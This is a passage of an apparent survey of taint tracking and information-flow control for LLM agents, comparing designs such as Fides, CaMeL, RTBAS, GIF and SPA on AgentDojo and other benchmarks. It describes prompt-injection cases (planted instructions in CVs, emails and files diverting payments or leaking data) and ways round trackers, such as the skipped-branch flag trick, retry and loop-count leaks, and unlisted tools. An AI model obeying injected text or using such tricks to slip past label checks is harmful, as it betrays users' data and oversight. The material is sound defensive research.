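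Costa and colleagues did not use typed answers in their benchmark tests, and they hid data only when its integrity label required it, so the tests are little evidence of how well typed answers work. They classify only 5% of the benchmark's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent reads, compared with about 43% of its Slack and banking tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which Fides is designed to block. Fides also needs a model that can keep track of variables, and GPT-4o sometimes confused their names.

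In Fides, the language model decides which variables to open, and opening a variable adds its label to the context. Ordinary code makes the policy checks. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* wrongly claims that the model performs all of Fides's policy enforcement, which would make it vulnerable to persuasion.

### Writing the program first

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, fixes the steps of a task before the agent reads any untrusted data. A trusted model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks the label of each value separately.

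For the project summary, the program might search the inbox, have a quarantined model summarise the results, look up the manager's address in the company directory, and send the summary there. No email can add a step or change the recipient, because the program is written before the interpreter opens any email. The summary carries the emails' labels, but the address carries only the directory's, so the emails don't affect a later step that uses only the address.

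*SPA* (2026), a planner of the same kind for agents that keep data between requests, gives an explicit rule for this. If step *s* uses the values *x*₁ to *xₙ*, its label is

λ(*s*) = *pc* ⊔ λ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(*xₙ*)

where ⊔ is the join and *pc*, the program-counter label, is the label of the circumstances in which the step runs. Suppose a program sends an alert only if an email contains the word "urgent". The alert's wording may come entirely from the user, but whether the assistant sends it depends on the email, so *pc* adds the email's label to the step. SPA allows a tool call only if the combined label satisfies that tool's policy. When it displays results to the user, it can redact the restricted items and show the rest.

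The drawback is that the model has to plan without seeing the data. A program can include branches for situations the model expects, such as a meeting request or an out-of-office reply. But if the user asks the assistant to deal with whatever arrived overnight, the right steps may depend on an email that nobody anticipated. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that doesn't require a trusted plan. Its agents can adapt as they work, but the paper doesn't claim that the runtime stops untrusted data from redirecting them.

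Using Python also causes problems. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a study of what companies would need in order to use the design, points out that Python lets variables change type, lets errors redirect a program, and lets code inspect and alter itself. These features make it hard to prove in advance where information can go. The study recommends a small language designed for security instead, but developers would then have to maintain a language they don't know well.

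### Keeping only the labels that mattered

If an assistant answers a question about the lunch menu, a layoffs email in its context probably didn't affect the answer. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. According to Costa and colleagues, the method finds a subset of the inputs that is enough to produce a similar answer, then regenerates the answer from that subset alone.

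Generating the answer again makes it safe to drop the other labels, because a new answer written without the layoffs email can't copy anything from it. If the software instead kept the original answer and removed the email's label because it guessed the email was irrelevant, a wrong guess would let the assistant send confidential text as if it were public. The choice of inputs for the new answer could still reveal a little about the others, because the software uses all of them to choose.

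Siddiqui and colleagues tested two versions of their method. One puts retrieved documents in the prompt, and the other uses a language model that consults similar stored examples as it predicts each word. In an agent setting, their method did better in more than 85% of cases than a baseline model asked to predict the label of its own output. This figure doesn't measure how many more actions the method allows than cautious tracking does.

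Searching for the right subset is also expensive. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, estimate that even an optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical system with four to six levels of label. Their alternative, RTBAS, needs one extra call for each message the agent generates:

1. The software divides the conversation history into labelled regions.
2. A screener estimates which regions matter for the next message or tool call.
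3. The software joins the labels of those regions.
4. It masks every region whose label is more restrictive than the result.
5. The agent's model writes its tool call from what remains. If the joined label breaks the tool's policy, the software asks the user.

Suppose the assistant has read a stranger's email and the user now asks it to book a meeting room. The screener selects only the user's request, so the booking is labeled trusted and public. The software masks the email and lets the booking proceed. If the email contained the room number, the screener should have selected it, and the assistant can't finish the job. If the screener selects the email unnecessarily, the user gets an unneeded question. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that the screener's mistakes reduce usefulness but not security. This is a good argument for text copied from masked regions, provided the labels are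 right. However, RTBAS treats any unlabeled region as public and trusted, so a forgotten label creates a security hole.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One uses a language model to judge which regions matter. The other uses attention scores from a small open model to estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output, and a classifier turns these scores into a yes or no for each region. The classifier had 81% accuracy on held-out data, but its training examples came from AgentDojo, which they also used to test the whole system.

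On AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, with GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. In one office case, it did not track a possible injection because the text containing it was written by the user and labeled as trusted. Under attack, task completion fell by less than 1% with the judge and by 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with the attention screener. On Slack tasks, which often involve acting on untrusted web pages, the agent completed only 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention screener. In these tests, the software skipped suspicious calls instead of asking a user about them, so completion would be higher if users approved the legitimate calls. Both screeners roughly doubled the time and cost of banking tasks.

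A second test looked at accidental disclosure in 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks. The table counts the tasks in which each method asked the user for no good reason, or failed to ask when a call needed private data:

| Method | Unnecessary question | Missing question |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 11 | 0 |
| Mask all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |
| RTBAS with judge | 3 | 4 |
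| RTBAS with attention scores | 6 | 4 |

The paper reports these results as false-positive and false-negative rates, but its text swaps their definitions. RTBAS masks the private data it considers irrelevant, so a missing question is more likely to result in a flight booking that fails for lack of a card number than in a data leak.

Zhong and colleagues also checked how often each method identified exactly the right categories of private data for a call. The judge did so 70% of the time. The attention screener did so 57% of the time, about as often as a method that assumes every call leaks everything.

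### Scoring influence between tokens

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure influence more rigorously. Its method, Geometric Information Flow, makes small random changes to a passage's embedding, the numbers that represent it inside the model. It then calculates how much these changes shift the probabilities of the next token. The passage gets a low score if the shift is small.

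In one example, a hiring assistant must recommend only candidates with at least five years of relevant experience. An applicant with two years of JavaScript experience puts an instruction in their CV telling the assistant to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant complies. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the injected instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to everything else.

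The score is

GIF = ½ Σ log(1 + *τλᵢ*)

where *τ* sets the size of the random changes. Each *λᵢ* measures how strongly the output responds to a change in one direction, and a direction with no effect adds nothing. Štorek and colleagues prove that the true information flow is at most this score plus an error that shrinks faster than *τ* as the changes get smaller. The proof is machine-checked in Lean.

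GIF's guarantee is narrower than a taint tracker's. It covers only tiny changes to the text the model read, and replacing one password with another or removing an injected instruction is a large change. The practical system also estimates a simpler version of the score, and uses it to rank tokens rather than to limit leakage. A small stand-in model can do the ranking. When Qwen3 0.6B scored sessions generated by GPT-OSS-120B, which is 200 times larger, a combined measure of precision and recall changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. Using a stand-in reduces the compute GIF needs and lets it work with closed models, but the proof then applies to the stand-in rather than the model that acted.

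Štorek and colleagues tested the ranking on sessions from six open-weight models. For each tool call, they counted how many of the 50 most influential tokens came from text the benchmark had marked as an injection or as private. The table shows how well this count separated sessions with a violation from those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tested their own version of RTBAS's attention scores.

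| Benchmark | Type of violation | GIF | Attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | Prompt injection | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | Disclosure of private data | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF was clearly worse at finding disclosures of private data than at finding injections. Even these results assume that something has already identified the private or malicious text, as the benchmark's labels did. The poor results for attention scores suggest that RTBAS would mask or question the wrong things more often. They don't mean that it leaks, because it masks whatever its screener leaves out.

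GIF can detect an injection's influence even when a benchmark counts the attack as a failure. In one case, an injected instruction told an agent to forward the text of a particular email to an attacker. The agent wrote to the attacker's address but sent details of a calendar event instead, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF traced 31% of the influence on the recipient's address to the injection, while attention scores attributed the address mainly to neutral text.

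A passage's influence on an action doesn't show that the action is harmful, since a user may want the agent to act on a web page's contents. In a second test, GIF therefore gave a language model the task, the proposed action, and the one to three most influential passages, and the model answered allow or deny. The model did 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as when it was given the entire session. With one passage, it used 63–73% fewer tokens on the two injection benchmarks, but only about 20–25% fewer on AgentDAM, where the sessions were already short.

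A mistake in GIF is more dangerous than one in RTBAS because the agent's model has already read everything when it writes the tool call. If GIF ranks the layoffs email fourth and passes on only the top three passages, the second model may allow a message that paraphrases the email.

*AgentKernel* (2026), an operating system for agents, takes a similar risk with memory. It estimates which parts of a session support each stored item and labels the item accordingly, instead of giving every item the label of the whole session. If it misses a source, the item's label is too permissive. An attacker can try to cause this by writing text that blurs the boundaries between sources. *AgentKernel* describes labelling by session as a way to avoid the problem, but an impractical one for interactive agents.

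### Dividing the work among agents

Designs can also limit label creep by giving each agent its own context. If one agent reads the inbox and another manages the calendar, a confidential email needn't restrict the calendar agent. But agents have to exchange results, and the labels on a result also apply to the agent that receives it.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without a language model. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, in which some calls needed the results of earlier ones. They divided the calls among five agents and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received or passed on sensitive data, kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. They measured utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran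 under one.

One study compared nine ways of connecting the agents, including a full mesh, where every agent can contact every other, a ring, and a star, where messages go through a central coordinator. Systems with a higher density, meaning a larger share of the possible direct links, generally lost less utility (rank correlation −0.96). This makes sense because a message that goes straight to its destination doesn't add labels to any agent in between. With four sensitive calls per task, the star lost about five percentage points more than an ideal layout with exactly the links the task needed, and the ring lost about three points more. The mesh matched the ideal.

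More links also mean more traffic to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparser random network can come close to the mesh, and say one type they tested would have 70% fewer links on average. But they kept only networks in which every agent was reachable, and their five-agent example of that type had a density of 0.7, or only 30% fewer links than the mesh. Utility loss also fell when they added agents or gave all the sensitive tools to a few agents. For example, a company could have a single agent handle all its financial data.

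Even the ideal layout lost utility, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that layout alone isn't enough and that systems also need a safe way to relax labels. This is convincing, since nothing in their simulation could remove a label. The size of the loss is less certain, because they counted every tool call made under a sensitive label, although many such calls would be allowed in practice, such as looking up another record in the same private database.

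### Declassification

Declassification deliberately relaxes a confidentiality label so that data can go to someone the label excludes. For example, the user might read the assistant's summary of some emails and agree to send it to a lawyer who couldn't read the originals. The equivalent for integrity is endorsement, which lets an agent treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, as when the user checks a supplier's invoice and tells the assistant to pay it.

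*Agent libOS* describes a release rule by what information it releases, who may release it, where and when. Each of its own approvals works once and covers one agent, one destination and one exact message, along with the versions of the data and policy behind it. If the assistant changes a sentence after the user approves the summary, it needs a new approval. This prevents an old approval from being used to send something else if the assistant follows an injected instruction. The system can't control what the lawyer does with the summary once it arrives.

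*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lets an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer set policy. Text from outside must not be able to expand an agent's permissions, and any exception has to follow the policy. A digital signature can prove that a code change came from a known maintainer, but not that the change is safe. In a company, who can authorise a release also depends on the data. The mail assistant's user can reasonably release their own travel plans, but being able to read the layoffs email may not give them the authority to share it.

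Asking a person about every exception brings back the approval fatigue that makes people turn content filters off. Some systems therefore use a language model to help decide. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, when private records are about to go to an unknown recipient, a model checks the message and answers only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could reveal the records. If the model wrongly answers SAFE, the data gets out. For these recipients, the system therefore depends on a content check, which can miss the same paraphrases and inferences as other content filters.

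*SafeFlow* (2026), a system for groups of agents, lets the model point to evidence, but the model's explanation can't authorise a release by itself. *Agent libOS* similarly lets a classifier block an action or refer it to someone else, but not approve it. So a model that wrongly classifies a message as harmless can't override the label. The drawback is that someone still has to approve legitimate exceptions or write a rule for them in advance.

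## How many benchmark attacks does taint tracking stop, and at what cost?

Taint tracking with policy checks turned on stops nearly every attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark that designers of taint-tracking systems use most. The checks also stop a lot of ordinary work. An unprotected agent completes roughly 70–85% of the benchmark's tasks, while most designs with checks complete 30–60% unless a person is there to approve blocked actions.

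### How AgentDojo keeps score

*AgentDojo* (2024) gives an agent simulated tools and data in four settings: an office suite, travel booking, banking and Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and a set of injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have, such as getting the agent to invite a stranger to a Slack workspace. Each test plants an instruction in something the agent will read while working on a user task.

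The benchmark's original version had 629 cases, each pairing a user task with an injection task from the same setting. *SecOPD* (2026) lists 949 cases for version 1.2.1, 560 of them in the office suite. Costa and colleagues count 36 injection tasks in the version they used to test Fides.

After each run, code checks whether the agent met the user's goal and whether it met the attacker's. An agent can do both, for example by paying the user's bill and then sending money to the attacker. Testers usually report the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate.

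### Fides with GPT-4o and o1

Costa and colleagues used an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools, because it was the most effective one against GPT-4o on the benchmark's leaderboard. After correcting the scores by hand, they counted 152 successful injections against a plain GPT-4o agent and 21 against Fides with its policy checks off. None succeeded against any agent with the checks on.

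The paper says almost all attacks succeed against the plain agent, but the 36 injection tasks make more than 900 pairs, so the 152 successful attacks are only about one in six. Attacks succeeded most often in Slack, with 60 successes in about 105 cases before correction. The checks matter more than hiding data in variables. Asking the model at the start which tools it needs and removing the others let through 20 injections, about as many as Fides did without checks.

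The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with no attack under way. The last column is the simple mean of the four settings.

| Model | Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| | Plain with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
| | Fides without checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 61 |
| | Fides with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |
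| o1 | Plain | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84 |
| | Plain with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44 |
| | Fides without checks | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78 |
| | Fides with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 61 |

With GPT-4o, working through variables in Fides lowered performance by 24 percentage points, and the policy checks lowered it by another 11. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the variables lowered it by only 6 points, but the checks lowered it by 17. A better model can learn to handle variables, but the policy still forbids actions such as paying a bill because a file said so.

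Fides does better than the plain agent with checks except on travel tasks. Many of these tasks use tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted text, so the checks don't block the plain agent, while Fides still has to manage variables.

GPT-4o completed some tasks by lucky guesses. Costa and colleagues also tested a version of Fides that could not read hidden data. They classify every travel task as requiring this data, yet this version completed 43% of them with GPT-4o and 2% with o1. With GPT-4o, for instance, it recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings.

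The gap between the agents narrows under attack because the plain GPT-4o agent's mean falls from 84% to 72%, while Fides with checks stays at 50%.

### What "none" means

AgentDojo itself did not report zero. It counted three successful attacks against Fides with checks, and the results for the plain agent with checks add up to 18 (the paper prints the total as 20). Costa and colleagues looked at each case and reclassified all of them, for three kinds of reason:

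- The benchmark counted an attack as soon as the agent requested a tool, even though the policy then blocked the call. This is a scoring error.
- The policy allowed the action. One injection adds an event with no other participants to the user's calendar, which reveals nothing to anyone.
- The attack changed only what the agent told the user, such as adding praise for a particular hotel.

An attacker still wanted the last two kinds, and the user didn't ask for them, so "none" means no attack broke the policy.

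Costa and colleagues also set the labels according to where the benchmark's injections appear, so they were certain to be correct. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are correct, but it doesn't measure how often a company would label its data correctly.

The tests used a looser policy than the consequential-action policy in the paper's formal description. For payments, bookings and similar actions, it checked whether untrusted text had influenced the choice of tool, but ignored where the arguments came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the quarantined model copies a false account number from it. The looser policy would allow the payment because the user chose to pay. The stricter policy would block it, but would also block payment of most legitimate bills.

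### CaMeL and other reruns

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two injections got through in the designers' own evaluation of CaMeL, which writes its program before it reads any untrusted data. One was a payment that a document told the agent to make, which the designers place outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. The other was a false alarm, in which the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word and the quotes contained the text the benchmark was searching for. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a similar false alarm in the only attack counted as successful against its own system. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted a planted review that recommended another.

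Other researchers have since rerun CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) used the original 629 cases, and *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies enforced on several agent models. The table also includes *SPA*, a planner of the same kind, which its designers tested on 949 cases.

| Test | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 30% |
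| *Kairos*, one agent model | CaMeL | 0.2% | 38% |
| *Kairos*, another agent model | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40% |
| *SPA* | SPA without checks | 4 of 949 | 53% |
| | SPA with checks | 0 of 949 | 29% |

Planning in advance already provided most of SPA's protection. The label checks stopped four attacks, all on a single banking task, but lowered the share of work completed by 24 percentage points. About 53% of SPA's plans never ran, typically because they fed an untrusted result into a tool that required trusted input.

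Planning in advance isn't always enough to stop attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with its policy checks off, and on one model 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. In two other cases, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the agent wrote a program that read each instruction and ran the matching tool. The plan was fixed before the agent saw the file, as the design requires, but it let the file's author control the tools. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its completion rate fell sharply.

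*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss in task completion as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The o1 results for Fides support that prediction, except on tasks that the policy itself blocks. But reruns of CaMeL had completion rates of 30–40%, which are hard to reconcile with "modest." Some of the loss may come from a poor fit between CaMeL and the test setups, because the reruns used other models and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to its test.

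For comparison, Progent limits an agent's tool calls with rules derived from the user's request. In the *SecureClaw* tests, Progent completed 61% of harmless tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, and let through 24 of 629 attacks. Whether Progent is the better choice depends on how much harm one successful attack would do.

The choice of policy also has a large effect on how many harmless tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) started with an agent that repeats the user's request to the model as a defence. It completed 83.7% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. An information-flow policy cut completion to 33.2%. With the paper's own policy, which looks at the chain of events behind each action, the agent completed 62.5% of the tasks and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. The paper describes this attack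 rate as no different from the information-flow policy's, beyond the usual variation between runs.

### Newer models and attackers who adapt

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its tests because frontier models now resist the benchmark's stock injections even without a defence. An attack success rate of zero on a new model may therefore not show whether the taint tracker works.

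*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stock attacks with ones that adapt. Six times for each target, its program uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite an injection, tries it on the protected agent, and tells Gemini only how often it worked. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a filter that deletes sentences that look like injected instructions, stopped every stock attack but missed 28% of the adapted ones. In one case, the adapted text was a false bill with no obvious instruction, so the filter had nothing to delete.

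CaMeL resisted the attacks much better. Ma and colleagues rate it the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. However, the attacker in this test could change only the wording of an injection, which doesn't affect the labels. It didn't know which defence it faced and never looked for actions that the policy permits, though someone who had studied a taint tracker would start there. The test also left out the office suite, where the agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

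Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark, because CaMeL would need extensive new policies for each setting. They cite an earlier test on AgentDyn in which no attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed no tasks.

Kravchenko and colleagues built two versions of Fides with the tools in Microsoft Agent Framework and ran them on GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. One of their benchmarks, AgentThreatBench, covers poisoned memory, hijacked goals and stolen data. At most 3.3% of its attacks succeeded with ordinary prompts, but 5–31% did when the prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in data. Many of the successful attacks on one version used a path from the agent's memory to the user that its policy didn't check.

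On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios, the two versions of Fides let through 26–35% of attacks and completed 36–46% of tasks. With enforcement off, 30–40% of attacks succeeded and agents completed at least 90% of tasks, so Fides barely reduced attacks and greatly reduced task completion. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for Fides, and by their own account these left out several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as who may receive a message and which step must come first. They were also promoting a rival design, which let through no attacks and completed 87–91% of the same tasks. The result is weak evidence of how well Fides can perform at its best, but it suggests that a taint tracker with a generic policy can block half the work and still miss a third of the attacks.

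### How often a person must approve

Comparing 84% with 50% may be unfair to taint tracking. An agent without it is rarely allowed to act alone in practice. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for instance, asks the user before any tool call that does more than read. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore count those questions as a cost. They use two measures:

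- **Approval load** is the total number of approvals the agent needed across all the tasks it completed.
- **TCR@*k*** is the share of all tasks the agent completed with at most *k* approvals each. TCR@0 is what it can do alone.

Prudentia is a version of Fides that tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Before it reads hidden text, the model has to explain why it needs to, and it can ask the user to endorse the text as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But if the user endorses the email without noticing an injected eleventh task, nothing will stop the agent from doing it.

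These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Completed alone (TCR@0) | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, asks before every consequential action | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| Plain with taint tracking | 43% | 72% | 40 |
| Fides | 57% | 79% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 73% | 80% | 7 |

Taint tracking can also reduce the number of approvals an agent needs. The plain agent needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, while Prudentia needed about one for every eleven. This advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approvals than Fides did (43% against 50%) and needed three times as many approvals. The load excludes failed tasks, so an agent that fails at difficult tasks can have a lower load. Fides with GPT-4o had a load of only 8, partly because it completed just 56% of tasks even with unlimited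 approvals.

The researchers ran these AgentDojo tests without attacks or human participants, and assumed that a user would approve every blocked call on the way to a completed task. They counted the approval questions but didn't measure how carefully a user would answer the seventh or the fifty-second.

On WASP, a benchmark in which agents browse copies of GitLab and Reddit, injections diverted the plain agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the plain agent. WASP is an easy case for this design because its only user tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, which the agent can do without reading what strangers wrote.

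### Tokens and money

The extra steps also use more computing. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that, with GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.4 cents for the plain agent with checks, 1.5 cents for Fides and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. They had not tried to reduce these costs. Few companies would mind paying a few cents more to spare an employee an interruption.

Longer tasks could change that. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. A CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, while a Fides-style one added 29.6 times, because it sent the whole history to the planning model again at every step.

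### Leaks and unwanted actions

Few of these results are specifically about data leaks. AgentDojo's total combines leaks with payments, bookings and invitations, and some injections involve both a leak and another harmful action. One asks the agent to send the attacker money and put the user's favourite food, taken from past transactions, in the payment reference. The published scores are broken down by setting, not by type of harm, so readers can't tell from them whether taint tracking stops leaks better than it stops other harmful actions. WASP counts any diversion from the user's task, whether or not it leaks data.

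The distinction matters most for designs that drop labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into a tool call and keeps only their labels. On AgentDojo with a small Qwen model, it removed half of the label creep and let no attack past an integrity policy, although it missed a contributing input in 3.9% of episodes. This suggests that the method still blocks unwanted actions, but not that it prevents leaks, because an integrity policy doesn't check for missing confidentiality labels.

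Palumbo and colleagues ran one small test of leaks alone. An agent on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document and email the summary, and the document contained an instruction to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. When the only safeguard was a prompt against this, the agent sent the plans in all five runs. With label-based rules enforced, it sent them in none of 15 runs (five for each of three configurations) and still emailed an ordinary report every time.

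All of these leaks involve an attacker. The Fides tests could not have caught most accidental leaks, because the policy allowed any email or chat message written in a trusted context, regardless of recipient. Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on 37 accidental-disclosure tasks, which come closer to measuring these leaks but are a very small sample.

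## Which leaks does taint tracking miss?

Costa and colleagues' proof of explicit secrecy for Fides covers only data that an agent copies or transforms. It doesn't cover leaks through timing, message length, or implicit flows, in which somebody learns a secret from what the agent chooses to do. Other leaks happen because a label is wrong or because an action bypasses the tracker.

### Leaks through choices

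Suppose the mail assistant's user tells it to send a supplier the usual order note every Friday unless an email says the project is cancelled. The wording of the note is public. Each week a quarantined model reads the private mail and answers whether the project is cancelled. The policy accepts yes-or-no answers, so the assistant sends the note whenever the answer is no. One Friday the answer is yes, and the assistant sends nothing. The supplier can now guess that the project is cancelled, although no message contained private text.

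To close this gap, the tracker would have to treat the decision to send as private too, and so block the note every Friday, even in weeks when nothing had happened. Costa and colleagues rejected such a rule as too restrictive. It would also leave a mail assistant able to do very little, because the assistant reads private mail before almost everything it does.

*The LLMbda Calculus* offers a stricter guarantee through a small programming language for agents. Its machine-checked proof covers leaks through choices as well as copying, but not leaks through whether a program finishes. A program can read sensitive data in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, which limits label creep. The Friday instruction would still need an exception, written as an explicit line in the program that a reviewer could find. The paper argues that in Fides, nobody can tell from a given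 run whether an accepted "yes" was the intended release or a leak.

### Counting bits

A policy in Fides can accept a yes-or-no answer because it releases at most one bit, but the bits add up. In total, *k* replies with *n* options each release at most

*k* × log₂ *n* bits

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number that remain, so 128 replies can reveal the whole key. If each reply has four options, 64 replies are enough.

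Labels in Fides record the type of an answer but not the number of answers given. Joining two yes-or-no answers gives the type yes-or-no again, so a policy that accepts the first answer will also accept the 128th unless the developer adds a running total.

Metere's monitor for outgoing traffic tags sensitive values when they enter and checks for them when they leave. It also keeps a ledger that limits the total amount of information that can go out. This limit applies even to encodings the tracker can't recognise.

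A limit on the total number of bits an agent may release protects keys much better than short facts. If the agent releases 10 bits of a 128-bit key, an attacker still has 2¹¹⁸ possibilities to try, which is too many to search. But 10 bits can identify one employee among 1,024, and one bit can reveal whether that employee is on the layoffs list.

Messages that look harmless can also reveal a short fact when combined. *MNC* (2026), which presents a protocol that limits what agents tell each other to what the task needs, warns that deleting words such as "medical" may not help if the remaining pattern gives away the reason. For example, an assistant that turns down every Thursday morning meeting may reveal a course of treatment. In the paper's tests over repeated interactions, taking earlier disclosures into account when choosing each new one reduced cumulative leakage.

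### Branches, loops and retries

CaMeL, which writes a program before it reads any untrusted data, does track some choices. If a program sends an email only when a private bank balance is high, CaMeL treats the sending as private and blocks it. *The LLMbda Calculus* found a way around this. In simplified form:

1. The program sets a flag to "rich". The flag is public.
2. If the balance is low, the program changes the flag to "not rich", and CaMeL marks the flag as private.
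3. If the balance is high, the program skips that change, so the flag stays public.
4. The program emails a stranger if the flag says "rich".

The email is sent only when the balance is high, and at that point every label is "public". A tracker that follows only the steps a program executes can't label a step the program skipped. The paper traces this trick to a classic example that Fenton first described and Denning rewrote as ordinary program code.

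The second gap is that the tracker doesn't cover the retry loop around CaMeL's interpreter. Each attempt can leak one bit of a secret, because whether the policy blocks the attempt can depend on that secret. One bit would be tolerable, but a program that adapts to each result can extract the whole secret over repeated attempts.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* accepts the first finding. Its security proof for groups of CaMeL agents assumes that the interpreter tracks such dependencies, and the paper acknowledges that the current software may not. Both gaps are weaknesses in the tracking, but neither has been shown to allow theft from a working CaMeL agent. An attacker would first need to get the trusted model to write such a program, which is hard when that model plans before it reads the attacker's text.

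A loop can leak a secret through the number of times it runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes a program that makes one harmless web request for each unit of a secret number, so anyone who can see the server's log can learn the number by counting the requests. The paper suggests combining the requests into one, asking the user to confirm, or capping the loop. A cap of 10 still allows 11 different counts (0 through 10), which can leak about 3.5 bits.

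*SPA* avoids the flag and loop problems by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. In its planning language, a branch can't change a variable outside that branch, which rules out the flag program. *SPA* also gives everything inside a branch or loop the label of the data that controls that branch or loop, so it rejects a public request inside a loop over private data. It accepts or rejects a plan based on labels, not private values, so a rejection doesn't reveal the balance.

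### Wrong labels and unwatched tools

If an administrator labels a shared folder public and somebody saves the layoffs list there, the tracker will let the list go to anyone. Later checks can't catch the mistake because they read the same label. The formal guarantees assume this doesn't happen. Kravchenko and colleagues' system can work with tools that nobody has labelled in advance, but they assume that any label it assigns later is at least as strict as the one a complete manual labelling would have given.

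It can also be unclear how much text a label should cover. A forwarded email may have a press release at the top and a confidential discussion underneath. A single label for the whole email either blocks the press release or lets the discussion through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open problem, because the tokens a model reads don't show which stretches of text belong together.

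A correct label can become wrong when somebody tampers with the source. Suppose a company treats its internal wiki as trusted, and an attacker takes over an employee's account and adds an instruction to a page. The assistant reads the page and its context stays labeled trusted, so the consequential-action policy allows whatever the instruction leads to. The confidentiality policy would still stop private mail from going to an outsider, because it checks who may read the mail, regardless of who wrote the wiki page. This is a good practical reason to enforce both policies.

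Some actions never reach the tracker. FlowSeal, the defence proposed in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, has lists of tools that read, write and share. According to its published pseudocode, it runs any unlisted tool, except its own privacy functions, without a check. If a developer adds a calendar tool that emails guests and forgets to list it, the agent can leak data through those emails.

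Even a listed tool can do more than its request shows. If the agent runs a script that opens a file and uploads it, the tracker may receive only the request to run the script. SPA can run a tool in a container with no network access, which would stop the upload. A mail tool needs the network, so its developer has to make sure the tool sends only what the tracker approved.

### Memory between sessions

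Many assistants now store notes about the user and reload them in later conversations. If an assistant saves text from a stranger's email without its taint label, it can reload that text weeks later and treat it as an ordinary memory.

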